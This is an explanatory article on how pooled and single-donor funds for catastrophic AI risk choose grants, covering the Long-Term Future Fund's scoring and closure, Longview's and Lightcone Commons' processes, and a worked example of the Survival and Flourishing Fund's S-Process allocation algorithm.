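# Pooled funds for reducing catastrophic AI risk: how they choose grants and estimate cost-effectiveness

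## Who funds work on catastrophic AI risk, and what a pooled fund is

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Existential risk covers only the catastrophes that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. An AI-designed disease that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential, because humanity could recover. In 2023 the heads of major AI companies and some of the field's most cited researchers signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants in this area, quotes that statement in its 2026 call for applications. Plenty of AI philanthropy has other aims. In Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), ten foundations offer $10 million for community-led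 work on education, jobs and the arts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the kinds of work that grants for reducing catastrophic AI risk typically fund. For technical work, the fund recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, a research laboratory, and $548,000 for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Its larger policy recommendations included $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1.0 million for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation. It also recommended $289,000 for MATS, which trains new researchers, and $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, classified the 89 recipients based on their websites and put 86% of the money under AI and 7% under biosecurity. Some donors also fund work that governments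 cannot yet do. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly because regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to test for the right risks.

### Grants, funding bars and marginal value

An evaluator judges applications to a fund and recommends grants. Suppose a research group asks for $200,000. The first $100,000 would pay the lead researcher, without whom there is no project. The next $60,000 would hire an assistant, and the last $40,000 would cover travel and a better office. The evaluator guesses that each dollar does 10 units of good in the first slice, 4 in the next and 1 in the last. These numbers are the project's marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar after the money the project already has. The fund's funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which it will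 still make a grant. If the bar is 3, the fund grants $160,000 and keeps the remaining $40,000 for other applicants.

The average value per dollar is misleading here. The whole request would do 1.28 million units of good for $200,000, or 6.4 per dollar, which is well above the bar, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would fund it in full. The last $40,000 would then do 40,000 units of good, when it could have done at least 120,000 in another project at the bar. Marginal value also depends on what other donors give. If another donor had already paid the researcher's salary, the fund's first dollar would do 4 units of good, and the right grant would be $60,000.

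Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, requires each dollar of its global health and wellbeing grants to produce 1,000 units of benefit on its own scale. Dylan Matthews, who works there, applied this bar to the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. In a passage that *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reprints, he wrote that the foundation would spend $1.7 million at that bar for a 1% chance of bringing repeal forward by ten years. This implies that the 1% chance is worth 1.7 billion units, and ten years without the Act about 170 billion. Economists can argue about the 170 billion using data on freight costs, but the 1% is a guess, and grants against AI catastrophe rest far more heavily on such guesses.

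### Pooling money and pooling judgement

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and lets a fund manager, committee or agreed procedure decide where it goes. People often confuse this with combining the judgement of several evaluators, but a fund can do either without the other.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made its first grants in 2017, pooled donors' money and had a committee choose the grants. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the committee reopened applications for two weeks, then decided the grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion, according to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). By the time the fund's managers announced its closure in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the programme that housed it. The average grant was about $42,000.

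The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund looked similar to applicants, since a panel read the applications and published a list. But all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The round was therefore not a pooled fund under the definition above, although it did pool the judgement of twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders. Six worked in the Main Track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. The S-Process, short for "simulation process", turns the Recommenders' views into grants. Tallinn set how far he would defer to each of them and could adjust the amounts at the end.

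Pooling judgement can change the result a great deal. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, while the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Fairness Track recommended nothing. These sums don't reflect opinion alone, because money from one evaluator reduces the need for money from another. But the gap is so wide that the choice of evaluators probably affected the institute's funding more than anything it wrote in its application.

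More than 2,000 people give through the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the philanthropic adviser Longview, whose staff choose the grants. Besides a project's expected effect on global catastrophic risk, they consider whether its public case would appeal to a wide range of donors and whether it would benefit from having many of them. For example, support from 2,000 small donors can help an organisation show that it is independent of AI companies and the biggest funders, in a way that a single cheque for the same amount would not.

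A fund can also share its judgement without pooling money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) sets out what its evaluators would have recommended beyond Tallinn's budget, for any other donor to use. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, falls between sharing advice and pooling money. Several funders see the same applications and evaluations, choose whose advice to follow, and split the cost of any project that more than one of them wants in proportion to what each is giving that round. They don't commit money in advance, so there is no common pot.

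EA Funds gives three reasons for donors to let a fund choose grants for them: a fund hears about small projects that an individual would miss, its staff learn from seeing thousands of applications, and it spreads the cost of checks and payments over many grants. The cost argument seems the strongest for grants of $42,000, where a lone donor's legal and checking costs could take up a noticeable share of the money. EA Funds makes these arguments in an announcement that also asks for donations, though it concedes that well-connected donors who know the field may find better opportunities than a fund would.

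### The funders in late 2026

Governments and AI companies give too, often together. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. Its £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its other backers include Microsoft and an Australian government department. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. Private funders also run joint calls. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures offer about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

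On a regranting platform, donors give a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who alone decides how to spend it. On Manifund, the regrantor Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and published his reasons. Four other grants, made separately by four regrantors, gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons. Manifund also handles payments for grant rounds run by others, such as the $1 million round in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, where named reviewers award $5,000 to $50,000 per project.

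Single-donor foundations, funded wholly or mainly by one person or couple, can make much larger grants. The main example is Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its Project Tailwind offers founders of new AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build it at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

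| Type | Example | Whose money | Who decides | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or staff fund | EA Funds: Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | Donors of any size | Full-time fund staff | About $1M in seed money |
| Committee or staff fund | Longview: Emerging Challenges Fund | More than 2,000 donors | Longview staff | Over $50M in 2025 across all Longview's funds and advice |
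| S-Process round | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Recommenders, with Tallinn's final adjustments | $34.3M recommended in 2025; $20M–40M expected in 2026 |
| S-Process platform | Lightcone Commons | Several funders | Each funder, usually on evaluators' advice | About $20M expected in the first round |
| Joint call, public and corporate | UK AISI: Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropies | A selection run by the institute | £27M in total |
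| Joint call, private | Astralis Foundation | Two private funders | The funders, with advisers | About $10M |
| Regranting platform | Manifund | Donors who back individual regrantors | Each regrantor alone | Single grants of up to $150,000 or so |
| Single-donor foundation | Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Professional staff | Up to $20M per new organisation in Project Tailwind |

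The Longview and Survival and Flourishing Fund figures cover a year, while the others are for a single call, round or grant, so adding up the column would not give a meaningful total. The Longview figure comes from Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, and the first-round figure for Lightcone Commons comes from its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*.

The sums vary a good deal from year to year. According to the round totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's volume went from $2 million in late 2019 to about $42 million in 2023 (including $9.6 million organised by a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants), fell to about $24 million in 2024 and rose to $34.9 million in 2025. The 2026 estimate includes three rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2 million to $4 million each, leaving $14 million to $28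 million for the tracks where most AI work competes.

The two best-known kinds of fund also work at quite different scales. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended almost as much money in its single 2025 round as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its entire history, and its recommendations averaged roughly $386,000 per organisation.

These funders are less independent of one another than they look in the table. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, as the wealth of AI company employees clearly does. A crash in AI valuations could then reduce giving from several of these funders at once. One commenter replied that this might be tolerable, because money for AI safety would also matter less if AI had stalled.

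### Why the subject grew in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which is worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and many employees are about to become millionaires. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

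Little of this money has arrived yet, and not all of it will. According to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, the founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, and the company's value slipped to a little over $1 trillion within days of the listing. If both valuations count shares in the same way, the $112 billion had already fallen to something like $75 billion to $80 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

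The choice of causes is also undecided, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same people. Even so, Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, which would be a new scale. If 1% of that went to catastrophic AI risk, that would be $370 million a year, more than ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025.

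Most of these donors have no grantmaking staff. Zvi (2026), who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, describes them in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as very busy people whose expertise lies in other fields. He expects that without help they will give to safe and familiar names, be taken in by skilled operators, or hold on to the money for years. EA Funds is more concerned about recipients, arguing that the field has too few organisations able to hire people and spend large sums, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens.

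Evaluators are short of time too. Zvi reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications after the initial filter, and that the fund expected about 30 hours of work from each evaluator, or about nine minutes per application if they looked at every one. Zvi says he spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He and EA Funds both have a financial interest in concluding that new donors need help, because EA Funds is raising money and Zvi is an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, where evaluators earn 2% of what funders give on their advice.

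### Why results are hard to measure

A charity that hands out mosquito nets can give them to a randomly chosen half of the villages in a district and compare malaria cases in both halves a year later. Nobody can run such a trial for an AI catastrophe, because it would happen to everyone or to no one. Suppose a grant cut the probability from 10% to 9.9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement for one grant. In 999 cases out of 1,000, history would turn out the same with or without it. If no catastrophe comes, the funder cannot tell whether the grant reduced the risk or the risk was never large. If one does come, the grant may still have been a good decision. Funders therefore look at intermediate results, such as papers, hires or new laws, but Lightcone Commons warns that there are few reliable proxies for a good grant and fewer still that applicants cannot game. EA Funds expects most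 of its early-stage grants to achieve little and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, so a fund could make fifty respectable grants, turn down the one project that mattered, and see no sign of the mistake in its records.

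## How a committee fund handles an application

Since a fund can learn so little from results, donors have to judge it largely by how it decides. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, but it is still a good committee fund to study because its managers wrote frankly about their procedure, including the parts that went badly. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small non-profit that builds and maintains websites for people entering AI safety, applied to the LTFF for $99,330, about two-thirds of it to pay people for a year. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe how the managers disagreed over the application.

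### From the form to a score

Anyone could apply at any time, without an introduction. The fund had run three rounds a year, but Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced them with rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) thinks this gave the fund access to good projects that other funders never saw. It also made a lot of work. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023.

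Between May 2023 and March 2024, the managers decided on 825 applications. They turned down 153 at a first look (what they called a "desk rejection"), without a full evaluation. They approved 159 of the remaining 672, so the acceptance rate was 19.3% overall and 23.7% among applications that got past the first look.

The LTFF's chair assigned each application to a lead evaluator, called the Principal Investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. Some of the fund's managers also worked for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose published criteria are probably close to those they used at the LTFF. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its managers look for a concrete account of how the work would reduce risk, a record of good work, and a good use for the extra money. They also value what they would learn from trying something new, and try to screen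 out projects that could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress or making dangerous AI look safe.

Lead evaluators who lacked the relevant expertise relied on references. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, handled a $17,000 request from a researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. He asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both liked the project and the applicant. Zhang recommended the grant, but admitted that he had deferred to these advisers more than he would have liked.

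The fund had no standard method for estimating a project's value. Managers who wanted to calculate one chose their own tools. One was trying Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs, but found it slow. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, wrote that good grantmakers should have detailed estimates of their grants' value and careful evaluations afterwards, but that his own field wasn't competent enough to have them.

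At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the lead evaluator gave the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could score it too, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. Under this rule, one manager's high score could get a project approved despite lower scores from the others. With a threshold of 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would pass, while three scores of 2.8 would fail. The ARM Fund uses the same rule, and its other managers read the lead evaluator's assessment before giving their own scores. If the LTFF's managers did the same, their scores were not independent, and averaging them would have removed less error than averaging independent scores.

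The lead evaluator of the request from Alignment Ecosystem Development strongly supported it, but two other managers who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar for funding. They thought the group was spreading itself too thin across about 15 projects, and that mediocre websites might give newcomers a worse impression of AI safety as a whole. Oliver Habryka, a manager who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was not keen on any single project either, but he had heard from many people whom the group had helped in small ways, and he believed that good infrastructure work often looks like that.

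The managers voted and the grant passed. Zhang explains that the fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because a committee that funds only what everybody likes will miss the rare big successes. That seems right for a fund that expects most of its grants to achieve little. But the excited manager may be wrong, and neutral colleagues are then a poor safeguard.

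Most applications had only one evaluator, so there was usually nobody to disagree. Zhang said two or three people usually scored each application, with more for large or borderline grants. But another manager said in the same thread that one person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the result, and that the managers had been too overwhelmed to discuss much. Bergal, who did that checking, says the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

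### Where the bar lay

The threshold changed with the fund's income. Zhang and Parikh (2023) wrote *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* to show donors what additional donations would fund. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. The threshold for any budget is the score at which the money runs out. To protect the applicants, he and Zhang combined real applications into fictional ones, then showed which of these would be funded at each budget.

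| Money for six months | Threshold | A grant that becomes affordable at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models, $120,000 |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to change topic, after an earlier grant produced little, $85,000 |
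| $10M | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers think unimportant, $2,000 |

The fund's actual threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a large source of money. It then rose to 2.5, and by August 2023 to 2.9. The acceptance rate fell as the threshold rose. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), almost twice the rate of the following eleven months. An application with an average score of 2.3 would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed that December. A funding bar should rise when money gets scarcer, but as a result other funders could learn little from an LTFF rejection unless they knew its date. By spring 2024 donations had recovered and the threshold was back to about its early 2023 level.

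Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant. A recent graduate of a leading university wants 6 to 12 months' pay to explore a research idea. The graduate's mentor, a fairly well-known researcher, is excited about the idea, but the fund's managers are not. The graduate has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. Signs of unusual talent or dedication would raise his opinion, and any evidence of deceit would lower it.

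The Long-Term Future Fund later published a list of fictionalised applications to show what it had narrowly accepted or rejected, and these suggest that borderline applicants were often quite accomplished. One was an international law expert with influential papers on AI governance, who wanted $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic risk. Another, who had a full-time job in industry, asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of language models with readable programs. The largest request was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave.

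These scores had limited meaning away from the threshold. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear it, so they took little care over the exact scores of applications clearly above or below it. A grant scoring 4 was not twice as good per dollar as one scoring 2, and nobody could use the scores to estimate how much the fund reduced risk.

A single score for a whole request can also hide a weak part, so applying a funding bar requires judging each part separately. The managers sometimes did this. When Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI risk, received $121,575 for a year's work, they judged his other projects, such as an online question-and-answer site, less valuable than the videos. His lead evaluator still thought those projects were much better than the fund's marginal grants, and so worth funding.

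Most grants were smaller than that. In the year to March 2023 the average was $34,600, and a reader who analysed the fund's grants put the 5th percentile at $2,000 and the 95th at $169,000.

### Conflicts of interest, legal checks and payment

Managers with a personal connection to an applicant could withdraw from the decision. One manager, asked in 2023 about several research organisations, said he had a small conflict of interest with one of them and would probably recuse himself if it applied. In a small field, recusal often excludes the manager who knows the applicant best. It also cannot address looser ties. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, reported becoming sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

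Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which had supplied about 40% of the fund's money. In 2023 EA Funds began to separate from Open Philanthropy, partly to make people more willing to disagree with the larger funder. EA Funds said the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for community projects would step down, and that it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy.

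An approved grant then went to the fund's host charity. The LTFF was not a legal entity, and for most of its history its host was Effective Ventures, whose staff checked that each grant was a proper use of charitable money, handled the paperwork and paid the recipient. Effective Ventures preferred not to make grants below roughly $2,000, because the paperwork could cost too much relative to the grant. Zhang thought that charity law might also rule out grants for lobbying on legislation. At the ARM Fund, almost all approved grants pass the legal checks. Alignment Ecosystem Development received its money through Ashgro, a charity that accepts grants on behalf of such projects.

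Approved grants were not always paid in the same period. In the eleven months to March 2024, the managers recommended $6.29 million and paid out $5.36 million, in 141 grants. Some of the difference was probably grants still waiting to be paid. Recipients could return money if their plans changed, for instance because they found a job, and some did.

The fund listed most of its grants in a public database and, less regularly, published reports explaining some of them. Bergal stopped requiring these reports when a backlog of applications built up, and she let applicants ask for privacy, because she cared more about making good grants than about informing the public. In the eleven-month period, 25 recipients asked for anonymity in the public reports and 13 asked the fund not to report on their grants at all. Together they received about a quarter of the money paid out. Zhang has since grown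 warier of such grants. He writes that some work needs secrecy, but that some applicants may ask for privacy only because they find a public funder a nuisance.

### Slow replies and too few hours

Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, alongside other jobs. In the 2023 question thread, a manager estimated that together they amounted to about 1.5 full-time staff and made around 250 grants a year. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours and they handled the 878 applications from the year to March 2023, they had about three hours per application to read it, ask for references, discuss it and write to the applicant.

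Half of applicants got an answer within 29 days, but the average wait was 54 days because some waited far longer. The website promised an answer within eight weeks. After FTX collapsed, higher stakes lengthened the waits, as managers spent more time on each borderline case and held some applications back in the hope of new donations. Bergal accepted much of the blame. She had become the bottleneck because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked the work of managers, who kept leaving. Training a new manager took her more time per application than relying on an experienced one.

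In Zhang's thread, one critic called the delays a severe malfunction and asked why donors should not look for a different fund. Parikh thought this was unfair because the number of grants had grown enormously and the managers were mostly part-time. He had also heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Zhang accepted more of the criticism than Parikh did and pointed out that Manifund was faster. A commenter with long experience of raising money for charities guessed that ordinary foundations take three to six months. That comparison is fair, but a researcher whose fellowship ends next month cannot wait for either kind of funder.

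Bergal listed several remedies, including more managers, a full-time chair, a return to fixed rounds, and independent regrantors in place of a committee. Hiring was difficult because people who knew enough about technical AI safety wanted to do the research themselves, and Bergal was not convinced that they should give it up. The former manager who had worried about social circles suggested hiring people with more time and less expertise. Zhang began working on the fund full-time and Parikh took over as chair, but most of the committee stayed part-time.

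The LTFF's reliance on part-time evaluators was partly deliberate. Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that the fund wanted evaluators who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with building organisations, and become slower to change their minds or back unfashionable ideas. He also doubts that a shortage of evaluator hours is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. This may be true of the largest decisions, but it is less convincing for the hundreds of small requests in which the LTFF specialised, where the complaint was about unanswered emails. Parikh himself says that dedicated staff help greatly with small grants.

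### Why the fund closed

When the LTFF began, few other funders made grants in AI safety. By 2026 there were many, and Parikh and his colleagues thought other work was a better use of their time. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons. Parikh said these were his own reasons and that the other managers might disagree with some of them.

Parikh also found it confining to work within the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed the fund and was responsible for every grant. Most grants were straightforward, but a meaningful share of those that excited him most went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to politics. These took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the charity to legal and reputational risk. Over time, he noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the charity. He thought its caution was reasonable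 but did not want to keep working within it.

The managers could have given the fund's name to a new team. Parikh argued against this because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. Donors who relied on the fund's past grants were relying on the judgement of Parikh, Zhang, Habryka and their colleagues. The same problem applies to any committee fund whose members change.

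About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to give around $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and around $0.9 million to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. Parikh justified this to donors by saying that the managers owed them the greatest expected impact within the fund's purpose. The people whom donors had trusted would still direct three-quarters of the money. They had passed almost all the LTFF's applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent, so they could spend the balance without lowering their standards. The last quarter would let the new fund start making grants without raising money first, and would keep a place where strangers with a good idea could apply at any time.

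Habryka was both a manager of the LTFF and the founder of Lightcone Commons, so Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on the LTFF's money, which would have come to at most $140,000. A reader welcomed this but replied that the larger problem was that, in so small a field, the managers would inevitably give money to friends and former colleagues, which waiving a fee does not address. The $0.9 million also fits badly with Parikh's own argument, since it went to a team the donors had never chosen, though the sum is modest and he stayed on as an adviser.

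### The Transformative AI Fund and its neighbours

By contrast, Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time. He previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation and was hiring a full-time colleague when the fund opened. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund considers applications at any time, as the LTFF did, but it will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. It has the same host as the LTFF and can still fund individuals and companies, so it faces the legal friction that Parikh disliked. Parikh says the host is working on better procedures for such grants.

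EA Funds declined to promise a reply time until it could meet one, which is wise given the LTFF's trouble replying within eight weeks. It did promise quarterly public reports, with figures on reply times and explanations of selected grants, and asked donors to judge the fund by those. The first is due before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

The ARM Fund is much closer to the old LTFF. Some of the LTFF's managers are continuing there part-time, and its threshold is "likely" to be between 2.5 and 3. It covers only risks from AI and is also one of the funders in Lightcone Commons. A donor who trusted the LTFF because of its people has more reason to consider the ARM Fund than the Transformative AI Fund, but can expect its managers to be just as short of time.

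Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund had paid staff from the start, and it is closing too. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, about $690 each on average, and made six grants. Its process was more demanding than the LTFF's. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which at least two staff members must regard a grant as exceptional. This means that Longview, unlike the LTFF, could not fund a project with one passionate supporter and several doubters. Staff also write down the best case against a grant and predict its effects numerically. Later they check in with the recipient and ask themselves whether they would make the grant again.

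Longview Philanthropy says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it is closing the fund because a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention, while Longview's strength is advising major donors. This is plausible, since the fund wasn't short of donors but they supplied only about 3% of the money Longview directed in 2025. Longview will make the fund's last round of grants in late 2026. Donors giving more than $100,000 can still use its private funds, whose reports go only to them.

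The two closures have left small donors with few options that an outside body has examined. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses grantmakers before recommending them to donors, had relied on the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund since 2023 for its own fund on global catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for an evaluation, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to assess.

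## The S-Process: turning evaluators' value curves into grants

In the S-Process, evaluators estimate the value of each additional dollar to each project. These estimates determine how large a grant should be and what the next $50,000 would be worth once another funder had paid for half the project, whereas the LTFF's scores determined only whether to fund a request. Andrew Critch, who helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), developed the process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

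Zvi described the 2021 round in detail and says the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications. The 2021 round is therefore still a good guide to the mechanics.

### What evaluators and funders enter

Tallinn picked the 2021 Recommenders partly at random from people he thought would do the job well, aiming for varied views and a mix of new and experienced people. They declared their conflicts of interest and voted on who should stay out of which decisions. Each then drew a marginal value curve for every project.

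A value curve may stay flat or fall, but it may not rise. Some real projects don't fit this rule. Half a salary hires nobody, for example, so the second half can be worth far more than the first. The algorithm hands out money in small steps, so it would never get past the worthless first half. An evaluator can avoid this problem by entering the average value of the whole salary as a flat stretch of the curve.

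In 2021 the software offered three settings for each project: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money becomes useless, and the concavity, which bends the line between those two points. The line was straight by default. Later versions accept any curve that does not rise.

One entry on the list, "hold", stood for keeping money back for a later round. An evaluator who values held money at 4 per dollar will never give to a project whose next dollar is worth 3, so the value each evaluator assigns to "hold" sets their own funding bar.

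The funder draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. A funder who trusts an evaluator's best ten ideas but not the next forty would draw a curve that starts high and drops quickly. In 2021 the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money they held back. Recommenders did not know in advance how much money they would have to direct, so they had to value more projects than they expected to fund.

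The curves and the resulting grants are provisional until the last meeting. The software shows where evaluators disagree most, they vote on which disagreements to discuss, and they revise their curves as they change their minds.

### The algorithm

Once the curves are in, the calculation is short:

```
Inputs:  each evaluator's curve for every project and for "hold"
         the funder's curve for every evaluator
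         the funder's budget

Start with every grant and every evaluator's total at $0.

Repeat until the budget runs out:
  1. Find the evaluator E whose next dollar the funder values most,
     reading each curve at the total that evaluator has directed so far.
  2. Find the project P whose next dollar E values most,
     reading each curve at the total that project has received so far
     from all evaluators.
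  3. Add $1,000 to P's grant and $1,000 to E's total.
```

If the funder draws the same curve for two evaluators, they alternate. Multiple funders also take turns. The evaluators affect one another through step 2. When one gives to a project, that project also moves down the other evaluators' curves, so they may prefer to spend their next $1,000 elsewhere.

Step 2 compares an evaluator's numbers only with that evaluator's other numbers, so an evaluator who doubled all of them, including the one for "hold", would change no grants. This is useful because evaluators have no common unit. Zvi saw no clear relation between the values he entered and those his colleagues entered. He also thought that honest estimates for different organisations should differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody entered numbers like that, so the figures worked mostly as a ranking.

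The organisers can rerun the calculation with any budget, which is why they call it a simulation. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka explained to Chen that a funder can see which grants an extra million dollars would produce, and the reasoning behind them, before deciding whether to give the money. The result isn't binding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lets funders make grants that the process did not endorse. In that year's round the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already given it $1 million on his own initiative.

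### A worked example

Suppose evaluators A and B each direct $100,000 and are considering three projects, X, Y and Z. Let x, y and z be the amounts the projects have received so far, in thousands of dollars.

- A values the next dollar to X at 10 − x/20 and the next dollar to Y at 6 − y/20, and sees no value in Z.
- B values the next dollar to Y at 10 − y/10 and the next dollar to Z at 8 − z/25, and sees no value in X.

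A gives first to X, and B gives first to Y. Once Y has $20,000, B values the next dollar to Y at 8, the same as the next dollar to Z. From then on, B splits the money between Y and Z so that the two values stay equal as they fall. A gives only to X. B's gifts to Y keep lowering the value A places on the next dollar there, so it never reaches the value A places on the next dollar to X.

| Given by each evaluator ($000) | X | Y | Z | A's value for X and Y | B's value for Y and Z |
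|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 9 and 5 | 8 and 8 |
| 60 | 60 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 7 and 4.4 | 6.9 and 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 5 and 3.9 | 5.7 and 5.7 |

B's final split makes the two values equal, so 10 − y/10 = 8 − z/25, with y + z = 100. Neither evaluator would then want to move a dollar. A also benefits, because A values Y and B paid for all of Y's grant.

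### Averaging the evaluators

An obvious alternative is to average the curves and let one imaginary evaluator spend the whole $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included such an evaluator in its 2025 round, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used an average of all the Recommenders' curves, weighted to give each of them equal influence. It worked alongside the human Recommenders and did not replace them. (An AI evaluator has also taken part in every round, Habryka told Chen.)

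With equal weights, the average value in the example is 5 − x/40 for X, 8 − 3y/40 for Y and 4 − z/50 for Z. X and Z each start at half the value their supporter gave them, because the other evaluator valued them at zero. The imaginary evaluator funds only Y until Y's value falls to 5, then X and Y until both fall to 4, then all three until the money runs out, when each has a value of about 2.97.

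| Project | Turn-taking ($000) | Average of the curves ($000) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 81.3 |
| Y | 42.9 | 67.1 |
| Z | 57.1 | 51.6 |

Turn-taking funds whatever at least one evaluator is most excited about, while averaging favours what both evaluators like. Y therefore gains $24,200 under averaging, most of it from X.

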